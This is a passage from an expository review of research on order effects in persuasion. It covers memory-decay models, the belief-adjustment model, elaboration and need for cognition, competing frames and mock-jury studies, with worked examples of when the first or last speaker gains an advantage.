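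Memory research also suggests a different way of combining interval and delay. Bjork (2001), in *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory*, describes a "ratio rule" that he and William Whitten proposed in 1974, in which the advantage of recent items in recall depends on the time between items divided by the time from the last item to the test. Robert Crowder compared it to looking back from a moving train at telephone poles, which seem closer together the farther away they are. Two speeches a week apart are easy to tell apart on the evening of the second, but harder to tell apart a year later.

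Arthur Glenberg and his colleagues tested the rule with gaps between items ranging from 4 seconds to 7 days and delays before the test ranging from 12 seconds to 14 days. The recency effect grew in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio of gap to delay. When Pinto and Baddeley asked visitors where they had parked weeks earlier, the answers fitted the same kind of line.

If both messages instead lose half their force every week and the speeches are a week apart, the second always has twice as much force left as the first. Its lead shrinks only because both messages weaken. Under the ratio rule, the second speech's relative advantage also shrinks as the delay grows. Delay reduces recency under both rules, as Wilson and Miller also found.

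The ratio rule does not explain why Wilson and Miller found as much recency without an interval as with one. If the second speech lasts 20 minutes and people answer the questionnaire one minute later, the ratio is about 20 for back-to-back speeches and about 10,000 for speeches a week apart, with logarithms of 1.3 and 4. Unlike simple halving, the rule allows for some recency when the speeches are back-to-back, but it predicts much more after a week's interval. It also does not predict primacy, because a long delay before the questionnaire only makes the predicted recency disappear.

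Pratkanis and colleagues provide evidence that bears more directly on persuasion. They studied the *sleeper effect*, in which a message becomes more persuasive some time after people receive it, usually because something discredited it at first. In their last experiment, they divided 400 students into five groups, three of which read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week. One of these three groups then read an editor's note saying that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Immediately afterwards, these students' opinions were close to those of students who had read an unrelated article. Six weeks later, interviewers reached 294 of the 400 students by telephone. Students who had read the note after the article had moved towards the article's position, but students who had read the note first showed no such shift.

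If the editor's note counts as an opposing speaker, this is a delayed primacy effect, and Pratkanis and colleagues explain it with Miller and Campbell's model. In their account, the article and the note start with nearly equal force in opposite directions, and the note fades faster. Such an effect requires that the second message fade faster than the first and that listeners not combine the two into a single judgment as they receive them. The second condition could help explain why delayed primacy is hard to reproduce, because a listener who immediately weighs the two sides against each other forms one opinion, leaving no separate forces to fade at different speeds.

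However, the students read each paragraph of the article twice and underlined its main point, whereas the note was only a few lines long, and at the end only 8.4 per cent could recall its content. The article's influence might have lasted longer because the article was longer and they had studied it harder. When the article came after the note, it changed opinion moderately and its influence faded only slightly over the six weeks, which suggests that careful study made it last, whatever the article's position.

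An experiment by Ronis in 1980 points the same way. He had people spend extra time studying one of two opposing messages, and this produced an effect that depended on the messages fading at different rates. The message people learn better may therefore fade more slowly. In some settings that will be the first one, as Hovland and Mandell had suspected of Lund's students. Where listeners pay equal attention to both speakers, there is less reason to expect the first message to fade more slowly.

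### Remembering arguments and agreeing with them

Miller and Campbell's model takes its curve from memory research, which may suggest that people lose an opinion because they forget the arguments for it. If so, listeners who remember more of one side than of the other should lean towards that side. Wilson and Miller tested this by measuring relative retention, which is how much a person remembers of one side compared with the other. It correlated with opinion at only 0.28, so differences in memory went along with about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the differences in opinion.

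Greenwald (1968), in *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*, had already noticed the same weakness in the experiments of 1959 and 1964. On average, both memory and persuasion declined as more time passed, but they could have done so without either causing the other. Among people tested after the same delay, those who remembered more were only slightly more persuaded, and the correlations varied.

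He therefore worked with Rosita Albert and Dallas Cullen to manipulate what people remembered. Students read twelve arguments about American foreign aid, six for and six against. One group had to memorise only the six in favour, another only the six against, and a third all twelve. On an immediate test, students with a one-sided assignment recalled an average of 3.0 of the arguments they had memorised and 0.3 of the others. A week later the figures were 1.8 and 0.3. Yet the three groups did not differ in their opinion of foreign aid at either time.

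The groups had only 18 or 19 students each, so a small difference could have gone undetected. But two similar groups, one that had read only the arguments for and one that had read only those against, did differ in opinion both times. Knowing that the other side had respectable arguments seems to have mattered more than being able to repeat them. So in a debate, the audience can remember the last speaker's arguments far better without anyone being persuaded by them.

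Greenwald suggested that people remember their own reactions to a message more than the message itself. A listener agrees, objects, or thinks of an example from her own life, and these thoughts are what she learns. His student Robert Love had people read a message with three main points, either on making Puerto Rico a state or on electing the Secretary of State, and write a one-sentence reaction to each point. He then measured how well different things predicted their opinion, after allowing for the opinion they started with.

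| Predictor of opinion | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Favourable or unfavourable reactions written while reading | 0.52 |
| Reactions recalled afterwards | 0.30 |
| Main points of the message recalled | 0.03 |

When the students listed their thoughts on the topic, an average of 2.26 thoughts came from their own written reactions and 1.21 from the message. In another experiment, students listed their thoughts immediately after reading a dozen arguments, and most of the thoughts were their own.

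These figures are persuasive, but some of the contrast may not be real. Love's procedure had people write down their reactions, which listeners in a hall don't do, and this probably made the reactions easier to remember. Recall of the message could range only from zero to three points, and a range that narrow tends to produce low correlations. A written reaction is also close to a statement of opinion, so it isn't surprising that it predicts opinion. The experiments show that memory for arguments is a poor explanation of opinion, but they don't show that reactions cause order effects, because none of them varied which of two opposing sides came first.

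William Crano's 1977 paper, *Primacy versus Recency in Retention of Information and Opinion Change*, treats retention and opinion change as separate outcomes, as its title indicates, and each could have its own order effect. The distinction matters for the forgetting model because strong recency in memory with no recency in opinion would count against the idea that people are persuaded by whichever arguments they still remember.

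The model can work without that idea. Pratkanis and colleagues propose that people may remember well that they heard two messages, while the influence of each on their opinion wears off separately. The arithmetic of intervals and delays stays the same, but "force" now means influence on opinion instead of memory for arguments. A correlation of 0.28 is compatible with this version. But it is harder to test, because researchers can no longer use a memory test to measure how fast each message fades. They have to estimate the rates from opinions, which the rates are supposed to predict. To avoid this circularity, they would need groups who hear only one message each and give their opinions at several different times. They could then check whether the two groups' curves, added together, predict the opinions of people who heard both sides.

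## Updating belief after each speech or only at the end

Wilson and Miller found as much recency after back-to-back speeches as after speeches a week apart, which is hard to explain by forgetting. Other explanations are that the way a listener combines two speeches may lead her to a different opinion depending on which she heard first, even if she remembers every word of both.

### Opinion as a weighted average

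The psychologist Norman Anderson treated an opinion as an average of the messages a person has received. Each message has a value, which is the position it supports on the opinion scale, and a weight, which is how much it counts. The opinion the listener brought with her also goes into the average:

opinion = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

Here s₀ is her opinion before the debate, s₁ and s₂ are the values of the first and second messages, and w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the three weights.

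If a message has the same weight whether it comes first or second, order makes no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. Suppose a listener starts at 50, speaker A argues for 100 and speaker B argues for 0. If her starting belief and the two messages have equal weight, she ends at 50 in both orders. If the second message has half the weight of the first, she ends at 60 when A speaks first and 40 when A speaks last, so the net recency score is −20.

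A later message might count for less because the listener's attention has faded, or because she discounts it for contradicting what she has already accepted. Both explanations are common, and either could account for a standard finding about impressions of people. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* gives the example of a person described as "self-disciplined, logical, intelligent, gloomy, cynical, moody", whom people rate more highly than someone whose description starts with the negative adjectives. A reader may be bored by the time she gets to "gloomy", or she may have already decided that the person is admirable and not take "moody" very seriously.

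Yates and Curley (1986), in *Contingency judgment*, found evidence for the first reason. Their subjects judged how strongly two unrelated yes-or-no variables were related, and the early cases had more influence than the later ones. The researchers warned only some subjects that they would have to recall how often each combination had occurred, and the effects of the warning suggested that declining attention caused the primacy. But a run of similar cases is duller than most debates, so attention may fall less from the first speech to the second.

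The weighted average can also produce recency if the second message has more weight than the first. *Impression formation as a function of source credibility and order of presentation* reported recency for contradictory descriptions of people, and the weighted average fitted this result, with more credible sources getting more weight. The formula describes an order effect well once researchers have estimated the weights, but because it can fit either primacy or recency, it doesn't tell a speaker in advance whether to go first or last.

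### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to predict the direction of the effect in a 1992 paper on order effects in belief updating. In their model, a person treats her current belief as an anchor and adjusts it when new evidence arrives:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sₖ | Belief after the k-th piece of evidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) |
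| Sₖ₋₁ | Belief just before that piece, which serves as the anchor |
| xₖ | The k-th piece of evidence, such as a speech |
| s(xₖ) | How strongly the listener thinks xₖ supports or opposes the claim |
| R | The reference point against which she judges the evidence |
| wₖ | The weight of the adjustment, from 0 to 1 |

The reference point R can take two forms. In "evaluation", R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1, so any argument in favour raises belief and any argument against lowers it. In "estimation", R is the current belief, so a mildly favourable speech can lower the belief of a listener who was already strongly in favour. Evaluation is the more natural choice when two advocates openly take opposite sides.

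The weight wₖ given to each piece of evidence depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. For evidence against the claim, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁, and for evidence in favour, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁). The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure the listener's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Under this contrast assumption, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, a stronger current belief falls more after negative information and rises less after positive information.

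A listener might start with a belief of 0.5 and be fully sensitive to both sides (α = β = 1). If the pro speech has a strength of +0.6 and the con speech −0.6, each moves her belief 60 per cent of the remaining distance towards its end of the scale.

| Order | Start | After the first speech | After the second speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, then con | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.32 |
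| Con, then pro | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68 |

The last speaker wins in both orders, although the speeches are equally strong and the listener has forgotten nothing. The net recency score is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, or 36 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

The contrast assumption causes the whole effect. The con speech lowers belief by 0.30 when it comes first but by 0.48 when it follows the pro speech, because the pro speech has raised belief and a higher belief falls further. If each speech moved belief by a fixed 0.30, the listener would return to 0.50 in either order.

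For any two speeches, the score works out to α × β × p × c, where p is the strength of the pro speech and c is the strength of the con speech, ignoring its minus sign. The starting belief cancels out, so the model predicts the same order effect for a supporter as for an opponent. The score can't be negative, so primacy must have another cause. The effect also shrinks quickly when listeners are harder to persuade. If α and β are 0.5 instead of 1, the score in the example falls from 36 points to 9.

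Two speeches on the same side produce no order effect. Each closes a fraction of the gap remaining between the listener's belief and full agreement, so the final gap is the same in either order.

### Why the last speech might move people too far

A pro speech that raises a listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard for updating probabilities, an equally strong con speech should then divide the odds by 4 and return her belief to 0.5. In the belief-adjustment model, her belief falls to 0.32 instead.

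A person who follows Bayes' rule but gives too little weight to her earlier belief behaves very similarly. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows that such a person has a recency bias, while someone who only overrates or underrates all new evidence does not. Suppose the listener in the example gives her earlier belief half its proper weight. After the pro speech her odds are 4:1, but she treats them as 2:1 (the square root) when the con speech arrives. Dividing by 4 gives 1:2, a belief of 0.33, which is almost the same as Hogarth and Einhorn's 0.32. We therefore couldn't tell from her final opinion alone whether the contrast assumption is right.

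Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022), in *Learning with misattribution of reference dependence*, present an economic model in which a person feels elated or disappointed when an outcome is better or worse than she expected, and mistakes that feeling for a quality of the outcome itself. This mistake produces contrast effects and a recency bias. The model concerns learning from one's own experience, but something similar may happen when the first speaker has led an audience to expect a weak reply and the second turns out to be competent.

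*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* used a mathematical model in which a person hears two equally influential, opposing opinions in turn. It linked confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, to recency, although the bias might be expected to help the first speaker. *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, by Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, explains order effects on inference with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which two operations can give different results in different orders. Models like these can produce order effects without forgetting, and they easily produce recency.

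### Short and long series, simple and complex messages

In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the effect described above occurs in step-by-step judgment, when people update their belief after each item. In *end-of-sequence judgment*, people form an opinion only after hearing everything. According to the model, they then tend to anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for all the rest. This adjustment is usually too small, so the first item has more influence than it should.

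These are the predictions for conflicting evidence, where a short series has up to about a dozen items and a long one has 17 or more.

| Series | Messages | Step-by-step judgment | End-of-sequence judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple or complex | Primacy | Primacy |

Complex messages produce recency even when people give only one opinion at the end. Keeping a large amount of unfamiliar material in mind until then is tiring, so people update their beliefs as they go. In a long series, each new item affects them less, which produces primacy, as inattention does in Anderson's account.

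A debate with one speech on each side is a short series of complex messages, so the model predicts that the last speaker will have the advantage, whether or not anyone asks listeners for an opinion between the speeches. The prediction is less clear if each speaker makes ten separate points. If a listener treats each point as an item, the debate has 20 items and the model predicts that the first speaker will have the advantage.

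Asking listeners for a private opinion between the speeches should help the last speaker if they would otherwise have waited until the end to form one. Asking them to state it publicly may instead help the first speaker, because in the Yale experiments taking a public stand protected the first speaker's influence.

### How well the predictions hold

Hogarth and Einhorn sorted earlier experiments by length, complexity and type of judgment. With short series of simple items, the experiments had mostly found primacy when people judged at the end and recency when they judged after each item. The model was partly a response to this pattern, so these experiments are not an independent test of it. One of them, by Lund, found primacy with step-by-step judgment, for which the model predicts recency.

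Later experiments support the contrast assumption. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when the evidence conflicted. The recency was larger when the conflicting items differed more in value, as expected if the score depends on the product of their strengths. It persisted after training meant to help people understand the task, so it probably did not come from simply misunderstanding the task.

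Much of the other work comes from accounting, because auditors collect evidence piece by piece and revise their opinion as they go. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors and found a recency effect. The review *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) describes the model as an integral part of accounting research on belief revision. However, an auditor reading documents is not the target of two rival advocates.

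*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) used opposing speakers in a game about the length of sticks. One speaker wanted people to conclude that the sticks were long, and the other that they were short. People gave their opinion after each speaker's piece of evidence. They gave more weight to the second piece, and the effect was easiest to see when the two were equally strong. This matches the model's prediction for step-by-step judgment, though each speaker's argument was very simple, consisting of a single stick.

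Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested longer cases. They gave 159 people recruited online a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. The case had four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and a random half of the participants read the defence first. Some participants rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and others only after each side's complete case.

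Among people who rated every piece of evidence, the average final probability of guilt was 67 per cent when the prosecution came last and 48 per cent when it came first. The net recency score was +19 points, and the verdicts also favoured the side heard last. Among people who rated only complete cases, order had no significant effect on the probability or the verdict.

The model does not predict the second result, the absence of an order effect, under either reading of the task. Qiao and Lagnado call this condition end-of-sequence judgment, but participants did state an opinion between the two sides. If each side's case is one message, they were judging step by step, and the model predicts recency. If they were waiting until the end, it predicts recency for complex material and primacy for simple material. With about 39 people in each order, the study could have missed a small effect, but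 a significant interaction between order, stage and type of judgment suggests that the two judgment groups did respond differently. Qiao and Lagnado think that people who saw a whole case at once may have fitted it into a coherent story, in which sequence matters less.

In a second experiment, 93 people rated the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's only as a whole. Ratings of guilt averaged 61 per cent with the prosecution last and 55 per cent with it first, a difference that was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency requires people to judge the last side's evidence piece by piece. But the results are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about −4 to +15 points, so some recency may have remained. Qiao and Lagnado also did not test the reverse arrangement, with the first side's case rated as a whole and the second side's piece by piece,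 which would have been the most direct check on their conclusion.

The participants also said how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, so Qiao and Lagnado could calculate the ratings Bayes' rule required. When people judged piece by piece, their ratings were close to the calculated ones at each step. Bayes' rule produces no order effect if each piece keeps the same strength, so the effect may have arisen because people saw the same evidence as stronger when it came late, or because small errors added up over the steps. If the first explanation is right, order changed how convincing the evidence looked, but people still combined it roughly correctly.

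### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's success comes from its flexibility. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers the model as an explanation of how people take risks in a balloon-inflating game. The players could have used evaluation or estimation, and could have judged step by step, at the end, or by switching between the two. If researchers decide which of these applied only after seeing the results, they can make the model fit most of them.

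The formula also has no term for time, so it predicts the same score whether the speeches are a minute or a week apart, and whether the poll takes place that evening or a month later. This agrees with Wilson and Miller's result for the interval between speeches, but not with their result for the delay before the poll or with Insko's result for the interval. Explaining those last two results requires some effect of the speeches to fade over time.

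Replies don't fit easily into the formula either. A second speaker who exposes a false statistic in the first speech adds a strong message of her own and also reduces the value of one the listener has already counted. The model can represent this only as a larger s(x₂) and cannot correct s(x₁).

Finally, s(xₖ) reduces a speech to one number. The model treats two speeches with a strength of 0.6 as interchangeable, even if one relies on evidence and the other on the speaker's charm. It also takes this number as given, although a listener who examines the arguments closely may rate the same speech very differently from one who is half paying attention.

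## How much the audience thinks about the arguments

Several psychologists argue that thinking hard about an issue makes people lean towards the side they heard first, and that thinking little about it makes them lean towards the side they heard last. They call this kind of thinking *elaboration*, which means going over the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows.

### When the listener makes up her mind

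In the invented debate over closing a main street to cars, suppose one listener owns a shop on the street, so she has good reason to think about A's case for closing it. She wonders where her deliveries would go and remembers a nearby town that did something similar, and by the end she agrees with A and has some reasons of her own. When B speaks, she checks his claims against those reasons, looks for weak points and gives him less credit than she would have if he had gone first.

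Another listener lives elsewhere and came with a friend. He follows both speeches loosely and has no opinion until somebody hands him a questionnaire. He then forms one from whatever comes to mind, which is mostly B's speech because he heard it last.

According to the summary of earlier research in *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* (Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman, 2016), people who enjoy thinking form an opinion early and then look for confirmation of it, which lets them discount the later arguments. Other people decide only when asked.

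The first half of the explanation works only if the first speech convinces the listener. A shopkeeper who spends A's speech thinking of objections also forms an early opinion, but against A. Careful thought should therefore help a first speaker whose arguments are good and may hurt one whose arguments are poor.

Listeners who think little about the arguments can favour the last speaker without contradicting Norman Anderson's weighted average. In his account, the first speaker gains when a listener pays attention at the start and then gives the later message less weight as her attention fades. A listener who pays little attention to either speaker gives neither a head start, so the second speaker's only advantage is that his speech is fresher in memory.

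If that is B's only advantage, it should be gone after a week, while the shopkeeper's opinion should last longer because she has reasons for it. The account therefore predicts that a delay before the questionnaire removes recency among inattentive people and leaves primacy among careful ones. It would also explain why the first message might fade more slowly than the second, which Miller and Campbell had to assume.

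### Varying what is at stake

Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener tested the account in two experiments, reported in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*. They varied the order of two opposing messages and, separately, how relevant the topic was to the participants. Researchers commonly vary relevance by telling some students that a new rule would soon apply at their own university and others that it would apply far away or many years later. Both groups get the same arguments, but the first has more reason to think about them.

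The conditions that encouraged a lot of elaboration produced a primacy effect, and the conditions that encouraged little produced a recency effect.

Suppose that the main-street debate worked in the same way. These numbers are invented, as before.

| Audience | Support for A when A speaks first | Support for A when A speaks last | Net recency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | 55 | 45 | −10 |
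| Visitors | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| Half shopkeepers, half visitors | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A researcher who tested the mixed audience without asking who owned a shop would find that order made no difference, while two researchers who each tested a different kind of listener would find opposite effects. Haugtvedt and Wegener argued that roughly this had happened in persuasion research, and that differences in how much people thought about the arguments could explain why earlier experiments disagreed.

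Some earlier results fit this explanation. Lund's students, who showed primacy, may well have studied their instructor's first text carefully. The vaporizer trial fits less well, because most listeners probably had little at stake in it. Back-to-back speeches and an immediate questionnaire should therefore have produced recency, but they did not. Sorting old experiments this way also requires guessing how hard the participants thought, and it is easy to assume they thought hard wherever the result was primacy.

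The two new experiments are better evidence because the experimenters decided who got the relevant version, so differences in intelligence or knowledge do not explain why some people thought more. A personal stake can also change which outcome a person prefers, but counterbalancing removes the effect of that preference. It is still unclear whether relevance works through thinking or through something else that comes with caring about an issue, such as reluctance to back down.

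### Two separate blocks or one stream

In 2001 the psychologists Petty, Tormala, Hawkins and Wegener showed that the result depends on how the arguments are laid out. Participants read arguments for and against a hypothetical exam policy, in varying orders. Some read them in a "chunked" format, with each side's arguments in a labelled group, and others read them without such groups. The first experiment compared people for whom the policy had high or low personal relevance. The second compared people with high or low *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort.

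When the arguments were in labelled groups, readers who were more motivated to think were more prone to primacy than less motivated readers, as Haugtvedt and Wegener had found. Without labelled groups, the more motivated readers were more prone to recency. Both experiments supported this. These results don't by themselves show that the less motivated readers leaned the other way, since they may have shown a smaller effect in the same direction, or none.

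One likely reason for the reversal is that a labelled group gives the reader a place to stop and judge one side. Someone who reaches the end of "arguments in favour" knows she has seen that side's whole case, and if she is interested enough, she will reach a verdict that the arguments against must then overcome. When the arguments are not grouped, a careful reader notices that they support different sides and keeps revising her view, so the last ones still influence her when she finishes. A bored reader may take in the first few arguments and skim the rest, which would help whichever side came first.

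On this view, the first speaker has an advantage with a thoughtful audience only if the two cases are distinct. Speaking in turn separates them almost automatically, since a change of speaker marks the boundary as clearly as a heading. The cases are not distinct in a newspaper article that moves between considerations, or in a discussion where both sides keep interrupting each other.

Abraham Luchins's results are a problem for this explanation. People who read his two-block description of a stranger showed primacy when the blocks formed a continuous text, and recency when they did arithmetic between the blocks. If a division gives careful readers a chance to form an opinion, the arithmetic should have strengthened the primacy. His readers may not have been very motivated, in which case less primacy after a division would fit the 2001 results. Or a break may have a different effect from a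 label, since arithmetic distracts a reader from the first block while a heading shows her what it was for.

Qiao and Lagnado's murder case fits better, because judging each side's case as a whole reduced the last side's advantage, though it did not give the first side an advantage.

The same question arises in online shops, which can mix favourable and unfavourable reviews or group them. Pang and Qiu (2016), in *Effect of Online Review Chunking on Product Attitude*, report two experiments in which the effect of grouping depended on how motivated consumers were to think. Grouping had a negative effect on attitudes to the product among consumers with little motivation. This supports the general idea that the effect of layout depends on motivation, but the effect of grouping reviews is different from the effect of which group came first.

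### Messages that arrive weeks apart

Opposing political messages often reach people on different days, and a voter may have forgotten the first by the time she encounters the second. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this in two experiments published in 2010. They used *frames*, ways of presenting an issue that emphasise one consideration. For example, one politician might describe a surveillance law as a matter of security and another as a matter of liberty.

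Competing frames that people received together tended to cancel each other out. When days or weeks separated the frames, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. This recency effect appeared in people who relied on memory when asked for their opinion. People who judged each message as it arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

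Judging the messages as one hears them might have two effects, which a hypothetical example can separate. Suppose each message moves opinion by 20 points on a 0-to-100 scale, everyone starts at 50, and a listener who relies on memory has lost three-quarters of the first message's effect by the time the second arrives.

| Listener | Final opinion if A comes first | Final opinion if A comes last | Net recency score |
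|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on memory | 50 + 5 − 20 = 35 | 50 − 5 + 20 = 65 | +30 |
| Keeps her first judgment and weighs both messages equally | 50 + 20 − 20 = 50 | 50 − 20 + 20 = 50 | 0 |
| Keeps her first judgment and gives the second message half weight | 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 20 + 10 = 40 | −20 |

When listeners keep their first judgment, the last speaker loses the advantage, but the first speaker gains one only if listeners also resist the second message. Chong and Druckman's stable listeners must have done something like this, since they gave more weight to the earlier message.

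These results look like the reverse of Hogarth and Einhorn's, whose model predicts recency when people judge step by step. Part of the difference is time. The belief-adjustment model leaves out forgetting, and over several weeks an immediate judgment may matter mainly because it lasts after people have forgotten the arguments. The rest of the difference concerns the second message. Hogarth and Einhorn assume that it has more effect on someone the first message has just convinced, because her belief has further to fall, whereas the thinking account assumes that she will resist it. Both assumptions could be right, but only about different listeners.

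In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman tested the timing and repetition of replies and concluded that the best way to answer an opponent's frame depends on the audience. People who are motivated to form strong opinions when they meet the first frame tend, at least in some circumstances, to defend those opinions against later frames. A campaign that expects such an audience would be unwise to save its message for the final week.

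The recent experiments with homeopathy supporters, which compared a text on the scientific consensus with a text on studies favouring homeopathy, directly tested the effect of an interim judgment. In the first two experiments, everyone who read the texts rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was after each one. People were more likely to say that homeopathy does not work if the consensus text came last, a recency effect of 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. The third experiment, with 516 people in five groups, repeated the comparison and added two groups who did not rate anything between the texts.

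| Third experiment | Change in the share rejecting homeopathy when the consensus came last instead of first |
|---|---|
| Rating between the texts | +18 points |
| No rating between the texts | −3 points |

Before rounding, the two effects differ by about 20 points, with a standard error of 8, so the true difference could be from about 4 to 36 points. Without the interim question, the two orders did not differ significantly.

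Answering a question halfway through thus helped the last message, as the belief-adjustment model predicts, so an early judgment does not always protect the first message. The effect may depend on what people judge. These readers rated a field of research, and those who had just read about studies in favour of homeopathy rated it higher. They then learned that studies in the same field had found homeopathy no better than a placebo, which was awkward to dismiss after rating the field highly. If they had instead declared that homeopathy works, much as people in the Yale experiments took a public stand, that declaration might have protected the first text.

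The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of thinking. Supporters of homeopathy presumably cared about the subject, and they had to pass a short comprehension check on each text, yet those who gave no interim rating showed no primacy effect. But readers can understand a text without thinking hard about it, and nobody measured how hard these readers thought. Both texts also concerned the same body of research, so there was no rival speaker to resist.

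### Topics the audience already knows

Robert Lana linked order effects to the audience's knowledge decades before the thinking account. Ralph Rosnow drew on Lana's familiarity experiments, which began in 1961, for a classification that associates highly familiar issues with primacy and less familiar ones with recency. The thinking account would predict this, because someone who already knows about tariffs can follow a speech about them, supply her own examples and spot the gaps in the reply. A newcomer finds this harder, even if she is willing to try.

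Two other entries in Rosnow's classification fit the idea that more thought favours primacy. Interesting subjects and controversial topics tend towards primacy, and both give people a reason to think. But salient topics tend towards recency, although an issue at the front of people's minds should get more thought. The idea therefore explains much of the classification but not all of it.

Familiarity with a topic is also a poor measure of how much people think about the arguments. People who know a topic well usually have an opinion on it before anyone speaks, so they may give both speeches little thought. Welden, for example, attributed the order effect among supporters of fraternities to their prior attitude, without mentioning how hard they thought. Having people read about a topic beforehand to make it familiar may change their opinions as well as their ability to follow the debate.

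### Has the result held up?

Several experiments besides those of 1994 and 2001 had similar results, and most of them compared people with a high and a low need for cognition. In a 1990 mock-jury experiment by Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch, either the prosecution or the defence introduced an ambiguous videotaped confession and argued that it supported their case. The other side then argued the opposite. People with a high need for cognition based their verdicts on the first interpretation, while those with a low need relied more on the second. In 2011 Qiu and Wang found the same pattern among readers of positive and negative product reviews.

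Haugtvedt and Petty (1992), often cited alongside these studies, found that a first message persuaded people with a high and a low need for cognition equally, but a weaker opposing message then changed the minds of only those with a low need for cognition. This shows that thoughtful people resist a weak attack, but it does not isolate the effect of order. Because the second message was weaker, thoughtful readers would have given it little weight even if they had no attachment to the first.

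Mozuraitis and colleagues looked for the pattern and didn't find it. They had 32 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga read four arguments for and four against both compulsory voting and genetic engineering in food. Each student read the favourable side first on one topic and second on the other, and could not turn back to an earlier page. Every argument against had a counterpart in favour on the same point. The students rated each topic on seven-point scales before and after reading. They then filled in a questionnaire on their need for cognition, with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and took tests of vocabulary and reading comprehension.

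Attitudes fell by 0.45 points when the arguments in favour came first and rose by 0.05 when they came last, a net recency score of 0.50. The size of the effect did not depend significantly on need for cognition, but it did depend on verbal ability. Students with low scores on the language tests showed recency of about one point, while those with high scores showed almost no order effect.

The memory explanation was less well supported. Students with low verbal ability recalled relatively more of what they had read last, as the explanation suggests, but differences in recall did not explain who showed recency. This may be partly because the recall test gave students the headings of the four issues and reminded them that each had two sides, which is more help than people have when making up their minds.

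The failure to find an effect of need for cognition is weak evidence against the thinking account, because the estimate is imprecise. The difference in net recency score between students well above and well below average on the trait could be about a point in the predicted direction, which is as large as the effect of verbal ability, or more than half a point in the other direction. Mozuraitis and colleagues also suggest that their point-by-point arguments may have made the second side look like a rebuttal, whoever was reading.

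Verbal ability may confound the other studies, however. It correlated with need for cognition at 0.39 in this sample, so comparing people who do and don't enjoy thinking partly compares how well they follow arguments. A recency effect among those who don't enjoy thinking might come from difficulty combining two texts rather than lack of effort. Only the experiments that varied relevance avoid this problem, because the experimenter decides who has a stake.

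The evidence is more consistent about inattentive audiences than about careful ones. Smith's entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports the view of Wegener and his colleagues that people show primacy when they are both motivated and able to process a message. But it also reports that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who studied impressions of people, found that primacy and recency both tended to diminish as people became more motivated to process information completely, for example because they were personally responsible for a decision. The Toronto students with high verbal ability resemble Tetlock's careful judges more than Wegener's.

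These findings may be compatible, because people think hard for different reasons. A shopkeeper who wants to protect her business may think hard to defend the first view that suits her, while a councillor who will have to justify his vote may do so to find out what is wrong with both speeches. If so, careful thought favours the first speaker only when the listener is content with her first conclusion. Tetlock's finding concerned impressions of people, so it is a guess that having to justify a decision would have the same effect in a debate.

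A direct test would need many more people than the Toronto study had. Suppose that careful listeners have a net recency score of −5 and inattentive ones +5 on a 0-to-100 scale, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 40/√n, where n is the number of listeners in each of the four groups. A researcher would need about 125 listeners in each group, or 500 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the ten-point difference. Adding a third pair of groups for listeners who must justify their decision would bring the total to 750.

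## Juries and judges hearing two sides

Jurors have good reason to think carefully about both sides, and judges usually tell them not to decide until they have heard everything. If careful listeners favour the side they heard first, trials should show primacy. Researchers have mostly tested this with *mock jurors*, people who read, hear or watch a case and give a verdict that affects nobody. More of these experiments have found recency than primacy.

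### Why an early leaning might last

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a story of what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best. Dan Simon and his colleagues added that as the evidence leads a juror towards a conclusion, that conclusion also changes how strong the evidence seems to her, which they call *coherence-based reasoning*. Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, gives the example of a juror who believes a fingerprint match and therefore doubts the alibi, since both can't be right. If she had heard a convincing alibi first, she might have doubted the fingerprints.

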